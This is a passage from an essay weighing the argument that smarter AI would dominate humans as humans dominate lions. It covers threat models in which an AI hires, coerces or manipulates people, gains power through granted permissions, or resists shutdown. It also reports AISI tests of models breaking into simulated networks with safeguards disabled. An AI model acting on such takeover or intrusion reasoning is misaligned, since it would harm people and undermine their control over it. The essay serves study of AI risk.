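Gloor and Vinding argued about a much larger gap between people. Gloor's example was John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to develop game theory, the modern computer and the atomic bomb. Gloor used him to show that innate differences matter, because he achieved far more than anyone could with an average brain. Vinding agreed that they matter in many contexts, but thought von Neumann would have been a bad choice for taking over the world. He quoted a remark about bombing attributed to von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Vinding suggested Putin or Trump as examples of people with brains suited to gaining power, but added that their looks or other traits may have mattered more than their brains.

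The quotation is weaker evidence than Vinding suggests. Von Neumann was arguing for attacking the Soviet Union early in the arms race, when the United States had many more atomic bombs. The idea is horrifying, but that doesn't make it a strategic blunder, and ruthlessness is not obviously a handicap for somebody who wants to rule the world. Vinding's examples are also weak evidence, because choosing two people who gained power can't show which of their traits got them there. Millions of others may have had the same traits without gaining power.

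Von Neumann's career supports Vinding better than the quotation does. He advised the American government on nuclear weapons and missiles, and later sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, so he had far more influence than most mathematicians. But others made the final decisions, and nobody launched the attack he wanted. Similarly, the scientists who built the first atomic bombs created one of the largest increases in destructive power in history, but politicians and generals decided how to use it.

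Gloor could answer that von Neumann never tried to take over anything. We don't know what he could have achieved if he had spent his life on politics instead of mathematics. But his example shows that a person can add enormously to the power of a country without controlling much of it.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people are wrong to connect intelligence with dominance. They say intelligence helps an animal or machine reach its goals but doesn't supply them, and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Animals like us have that drive, they argue, because it helped our ancestors reproduce, and an AI has no such ancestors.

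They support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. This is good evidence that intelligence and the drive to dominate can vary separately, since there is no reason to think male elephants are much cleverer than female ones.

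LeCun and Zador also say that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". The Swedish data partly support this. Fewer than one in five chief executives of large companies were in the top 5% for cognitive ability, but only one in twenty would have been if ability made no difference. LeCun and Zador accept that intelligence was "key to social dominance" during our evolution, so their argument is that intelligence doesn't create the wish to dominate. It may still help people who have that wish.

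LeCun has also compared future AI systems to the staff of a politician or business leader, who are often smarter than their boss but have no desire for the boss's job. Many offices do work this way, but the boss's authority also depends on contracts, laws and other people who will enforce them. Some assistants do want the job. Stalin, for example, rose to power from the post of general secretary, which his colleagues had regarded as mainly administrative.

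The main reply to LeCun is that one party can dominate another without any drive to do so. It only has to want something the other needs and be able to take it. A farmer who fences a valley for cattle may have no feelings about lions, but the lions still lose their land. The people who hunted the last ground sloths in the Caribbean presumably just wanted to eat, but the sloths died out. A drive to dominate makes conflict more likely because it gives an animal a reason to seek out rivals. Without that drive, two sides can still come into conflict over land or food, and the result depends on what each can do. LeCun's argument is most convincing where the two sides want different things, as elephants and moths do.

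## What the human example shows about artificial intelligence

People who repeat the claim about lions are usually leading up to a prediction about AI. AI Impacts sets out the second species argument in three premises, which come to roughly this:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have greater cognitive abilities.
2. Therefore, if another "species" appears with greater cognitive abilities than ours, we will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
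3. AI will become that species.

Premise 1 repeats the claim about lions, with "mainly" in place of "only". Premise 2 is a bigger step than its "therefore" suggests. Lions had no weapons, no allies and no idea what was coming, so an advantage that was enough against them might not work against people. The premise also assumes that the new species wants something we have. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stated this condition in 2017, when he wrote that two species will have conflict if both want the same thing "and only one can have it".

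The best-known versions of the argument differ in how much they depend on the claim about lions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is the gorilla problem. AI Impacts quotes it as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines, which leaves open whether people would end up like gorillas.

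The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument. Its only premise is that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species, "more powerful than humans", and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith (2024) calls this "very far from airtight logic" and points out that we get to build AIs, unlike real aliens. Because Carlsmith assumes that the AIs are more powerful, his argument doesn't depend on why humans beat lions. But somebody still has to show that greater intelligence would make AIs more powerful.

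Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the argument its name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In his version, people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI would threaten that control by becoming better than people at the tasks they use to maintain it. Ngo adds in the conclusion that such AIs would pursue large-scale goals over long periods, and that by default those goals would not match what people want.

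Ngo's version holds up best against the evidence about tools and culture. It requires only that AI become better than people at whatever keeps them powerful, such as running companies, armies and research, so it could be right even if brains alone didn't make people powerful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. This definition describes cognitive ability if "steering" means choosing actions well, but if it means reaching the outcome, intelligence is close to power, and the claim that the more intelligent side wins is again nearly true by definition.

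### How large a lead would have to be

Premise 2 is easier to believe if one AI, or the group that controls it, gets a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that the leading project is more likely to get one if AI improves very quickly.

Suppose the leading AI systems all double in capability every d months, and one project is L months ahead of the next. Its system is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's. A six-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This is only an illustration, since nobody has a unit of capability that makes "twice as capable" precise.

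We also can't tell from the formula which ratio is decisive. Cortés's men had far better weapons than the Aztecs, who still drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders didn't want to try, so we can't tell whether its advantage would have been decisive.

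The size of the lead also affects what an AI would have reason to attempt. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who also worked on the AI Impacts page, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal, including finding romance, if it took no effort. But it is extremely difficult, so almost no one with an ordinary goal should consider it. The same would be true of an AI with rivals of similar strength, but an AI with a decisive advantage could take over easily, so many more goals would give it a reason to.

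Grace adds that the total amount of AI thinking matters more than whether any one system is smarter than a person. All the world's AI systems probably couldn't take over if their combined capability were slightly greater than von Neumann's, but they probably could if it matched that of a million human civilisations.

### Whether human success came from individual minds

Grace's main objection to premise 1 is similar to Henrich's account of culture. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of people who lived between Alice's time and his.

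Bob also benefits from better coordination. Alice might trade at an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and instant messages. Among people who share these advantages, intelligence makes much less difference. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which doesn't put them in charge.

Grace concludes that being as clever as one person wouldn't by itself make an AI much of a worry, and that even a somewhat cleverer AI would not invent weapons more advanced than a whole society's. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build an atomic bomb, even with von Neumann's help. A somewhat superhuman AI might contribute a lot to one project of that kind.

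Grace also gives the best reply to this objection. If people are powerful because they share knowledge and coordinate, then AI could become powerful in the same way, and may be better at both. AI systems can read most of what people have written. Grace guesses that this puts them in a better position to compete with us than the usual story about individual intelligence suggests.

The ability to copy AIs strengthens this reply. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. In Henrich's model, small groups lose skills because most learners fall short of the expert. Exact copies would match the expert, so a group of copied AIs would never forget how to build a kayak, however small the group became. But it also couldn't improve through lucky copying mistakes,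 as the kayak keel partly did, so improvements would have to come from further training or research.

Baumann thought AI could plausibly use knowledge from Wikipedia, but found it less plausible that it could use knowledge nobody has written down or tools that require a body. Grace gives a factory as an example of unwritten knowledge, since its machines embody a lot that even the owner may be unable to explain. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing nardoo is another example, because they could not have written down why it worked. An AI could copy the method if somebody made a good enough film of it.

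#### Who receives the power

Knowledge isn't much use to somebody who isn't allowed to act on it. Grace notes that the power people get from society depends on having a job, money, rights and an audience. An AI may have none of these. If a company sells the AI's work, the money goes to the company's owners, much as von Neumann's work added to the power of a government he didn't control.

People decide what AI systems can use, whereas no other animal decided what early humans could own. However, the people who make these decisions are competing with each other. An AI agent that can't open files, spend money or send messages isn't very useful, so its owner has a good reason to let it do all three. By granting such permissions one after another, people may give AI systems a lot of power without intending to.

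Grace also points out that much the same reasoning would make companies seem as dangerous as AI. A large company pursues goals and can do things no individual could, yet we don't generally expect companies to wipe us out. One explanation Grace mentions is that companies consist of people, who can rein them in. Employees can refuse an order, leak it or work slowly. We would lose much of this protection if a company's workers were mostly copies of one AI, so the comparison is reassuring mainly about companies as they have been so far.

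### A step that can happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding objects to using the gap between chimpanzees and people as a guide to AI. He argues that two large differences separate us from chimpanzees: symbolic language, which lets people represent and pass on complex ideas, and technology that builds on earlier inventions. People went from having neither to having a great deal of both, a step that can happen only once. Some abilities also have little room left to improve. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets so accurately that even a superintelligence could do only slightly better.

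Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". Hanson thinks goldfish can't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have whole sciences about minds and could understand much about a more capable mind.

This is a good objection to the idea that AI would be as mysterious to us as we are to chimpanzees, but a weaker one to the idea that we could lose to AI. The Spaniards and the Aztecs both had language and technology that built on earlier inventions, so no such step separated them. Moctezuma knew how many men and horses were coming, and his people learned a good deal about how to fight them, but the Aztecs still lost.

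Vinding uses chess to argue that people are closer to the limits of ability than we tend to think. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner might be rated 300. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest rating of any human, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. On this scale, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

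But a short distance at the top can still decide nearly every game. If D is the difference in rating, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A difference of 718 rating points gives an expected score of about 0.016 per game, so Carlsen could expect less than two points from a hundred games against a perfect player. Grace also notes that to win a contest you only need to be better than your opponent, however little room for improvement is left. But chess gives both players the same pieces, whereas in most conflicts the sides are unequal, and a much less skilled side can win if it has an extra army.

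Chess also differs from most conflicts because one player's gain is always the other's loss. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both die. A driver who makes it obvious that he can't swerve will beat a rational opponent, however clever. An AI could use this tactic on people, and people might use it to deter an AI by setting up a shutdown that nobody can call off, provided that the AI knows about it and can't disable it.

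#### Whether there is another threshold

The forum post takes a position between Vinding's and the second species argument. Its author notes that humans and chimpanzees are a single example, and that chimpanzees have no control over the less intelligent lions and leopards they live alongside. The author therefore suspects that humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not, and considers it an open question whether AI will cross another one above us.

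If there is no further threshold, the main difference may be speed. After people evolved modern-sized brains, they took hundreds of thousands of years to build up the knowledge they have now, partly because each generation had to learn everything again. AI systems that share what they learn could build up knowledge much faster. One commenter imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed within a few such days. That speed difference, only about 30 to one, would not feel like the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, but it would put the slower side at a serious disadvantage in a war.

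Thinking faster helps less when something other than thinking takes up most of the time. Medical trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse, and concrete has to set. Such delays support Vinding's argument, which is mainly against the idea that a single AI could suddenly leap far ahead in ability. He also says that his argument is no reason for complacency.

### Extinctions that needed no intelligence

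In a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Their counterexample is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. Scientists believe that plants helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere. It killed three-quarters of all species, including many animals that were presumably more intelligent than plants.

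The example shows that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, though not that intelligence is no help. It isn't reassuring about AI, because the plants killed animals without any hostility, just by changing the world in ways that didn't suit them. Many people who worry about AI fear that it could do the same to humans.

According to Richards and colleagues, one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or consuming too much of it, or by changing its environment. They say AI was doing none of these, because people supplied its electricity and chips, it couldn't physically hunt anyone, and people decided how many data centres to build. They argue that a superintelligence would recognise how much it depends on us and try to keep us alive, making cooperation far more likely than competition.

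But being needed is only weak protection. Farmers depend on cows, so they keep them alive, but they give them little say. People depended on horses for transport for thousands of years, then kept far fewer of them once engines arrived. Richards and colleagues largely accept that an AI could likewise stop needing people. They say it might decide people were superfluous if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and construction, but they expect this to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

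They also discuss whether an AI could manipulate people into doing the physical work, and suggest teaching people to resist it, as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. Such training is sensible, but an AI may not need to manipulate anyone. Stephen Hawking could get someone to pick up his cat without tricking them. An AI with money could hire people, many of whom wouldn't know or care who was paying them. Local warriors made up about 99% of the force that took Tenochtitlan, and most had their own reasons for joining.

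### Keeping intelligence and power apart

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". According to a summary of the paper, they separate capability from power and attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. This is close to Baumann's distinction, and the evidence about lions supports it.

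Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control, and controlling AI makes up a growing part of people's jobs. They list methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. On this view, a very capable AI can be safe if people don't let its capability turn into power.

The distinction between intelligence and power is right, but an intelligent AI may not lack power for long, because the owners of AI systems have commercial reasons to give them a lot of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor say their division of labour does not apply to superintelligent AI, which is the case the second species argument is mostly about. Calling superintelligence incoherent doesn't remove the problem, because Ngo's version needs only the clear enough idea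 of an AI that is better than humans at the tasks people use to keep control.

A related objection does apply to very capable AI. Lions never had rifles, but people facing a hostile AI would have other AI systems to help them. Grace argues that we should compare an AI with people who use the best available AI tools, not with unaided people. The gap would then be smaller, perhaps much smaller for large decisions that people can make slowly. Someone making one big financial choice, for example, loses very little by having to use a calculator. In fast exchanges, however, people would be at a disadvantage each time they had to pause to read the screen. They would also need to be able to trust their own AI systems, which might have the same faults as the hostile one.

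### A superintelligence in the Stone Age

Gloor's thought experiment shows how much an AI's power would depend on its surroundings. Gloor thinks a superintelligence placed on a grassland 50,000 years ago would probably run out of electricity or other resources before it could influence the world in its favour.

We can make things easier for the AI by giving it a battery that never runs out, a loudspeaker, a microphone and everything people know today. It could probably learn the local language by listening. It could then teach people to boil water and make better bows, and they might well look after it in return. But it couldn't make a second copy of itself, because that would require computer chips. Making chips takes very pure materials, precise machines and a steady electricity supply, and each of those needs mines, furnaces and thousands of specialists. The AI might know all the steps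 and still have to wait many generations for enough people to carry them out.

The computer could act only through a few dozen people who did what it suggested, and they could leave it behind whenever they moved camp. Lions wouldn't threaten the computer itself, but it could protect its helpers from them only by shouting a warning or giving good advice about spears.

Without knowledge of the modern world, the AI does even worse. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that a language model would have achieved much in 1950, even with the computers and code to train it, because there was no internet for it to learn from. In the Stone Age there was no writing at all, so even a very good learner could have learned only from what it could see and hear from one spot.

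An AI's situation today is different in almost every respect:

| What the AI would need | 50,000 years ago | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded knowledge | None | Most of what people have written |
| Tools it can use without a body | None | Software and machines connected to networks |
| Hardware for more copies | None | Large data centres, which people own and maintain |
| Electricity | None | Plenty, from power stations that people run |
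| Hands | A few dozen people, if it can persuade them | Billions of people, and some robots |

Gloor expected an AI to have a much better chance today than in the Stone Age, and a better one still in a hundred years, "if the tools are not protected from its reach". He mentions a *Die Hard* film in which a computer controls the street lights, which is possible only if a society has already connected them to computers. The condition about protection is important because a connected power station is a tool for an AI only if the AI can get into its controls. The number of tools in the world therefore matters less than how many the AI can reach.

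Baumann gave "a decent probability" to a smarter-than-human AI achieving dominance, partly because it might coerce people into doing what it couldn't do itself. But he expected machines to overtake people one area at a time. If so, AI could for a long time be far better than people at some of the tasks that matter while still depending on them for others.

### What people still supply

Physical work is the clearest example of this dependence. Richards and colleagues listed what would need automating before AI could do without people: mining, shipping, trade in precious metals, power plants, chip factories, data centres, internet cables, and all the logistics that connect them. They thought robotics was developing far more slowly than AI software, because software improves in a digital world where copying is almost instant.

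AI software has improved enormously since they wrote that in 2023, but people still do most of the physical work on this list. Much of it is already highly mechanised. A modern chip factory, for example, moves its wafers automatically, but people build the factory, repair the machines and deliver the materials. An AI that lost all human help today would run only until the power failed or the hardware wore out.

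This dependence has no equivalent in the history of people and other animals. Bostrom asked in a 2015 talk why chimpanzees hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that people are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. But chimpanzees never had such a switch, because they did not grow our food or supply our water, whereas people supply everything an AI runs on.

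That puts people in a much stronger position than chimpanzees had, but only if they act in time. They would have to notice the danger and agree about it, perhaps while an AI that understood them well argued the other side. By then they might also depend on AI for hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so switching it off could kill people. Like the men facing the gorilla, each company and country would prefer somebody else to go first. If copies of the AI were running in many countries, switching off one data centre would achieve little.

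### A test made entirely of software

An AI's lack of a body matters least on a computer network, where everything an attacker uses is software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

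AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, called Zero Energy, as a company network whose design had been through a security review. AISI left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find one the designers didn't know about.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that AISI included for comparison, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)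 reports that the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model would always succeed. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

The test conditions also helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network or trying to remove the intruder, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9 concludes that the test shows a big jump in ability, but not that somebody could use the public version to break into a real company.

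Even so, the test supports Gloor's view that intelligence makes the most difference in surroundings full of tools. All three models faced the same network, and only the newer two got in. That is closer to a fair comparison of minds than anything we have for people and lions. But the newer models may have had more training in this kind of task, so the difference could partly be one of experience, like that between Einstein and the experienced hunter.

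The result is very weak evidence about physical conflict. The simulated network couldn't run away like an emu or injure the attacker like a leopard. A failed attempt used some computing time, whereas a hunter whose spear slips may not get another try. With no security team, the network was also rather like the old lion at Siegsdorf, which was probably lying down when someone speared it. A defender who notices an intruder can change passwords or disconnect machines.

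Breaking into a network could still have physical effects if the network controlled pumps, power lines or weapons. The harm would depend on what was connected and how quickly people could take over by hand. AISI's test measured neither, and it did not include anyone unplugging the equipment in person.
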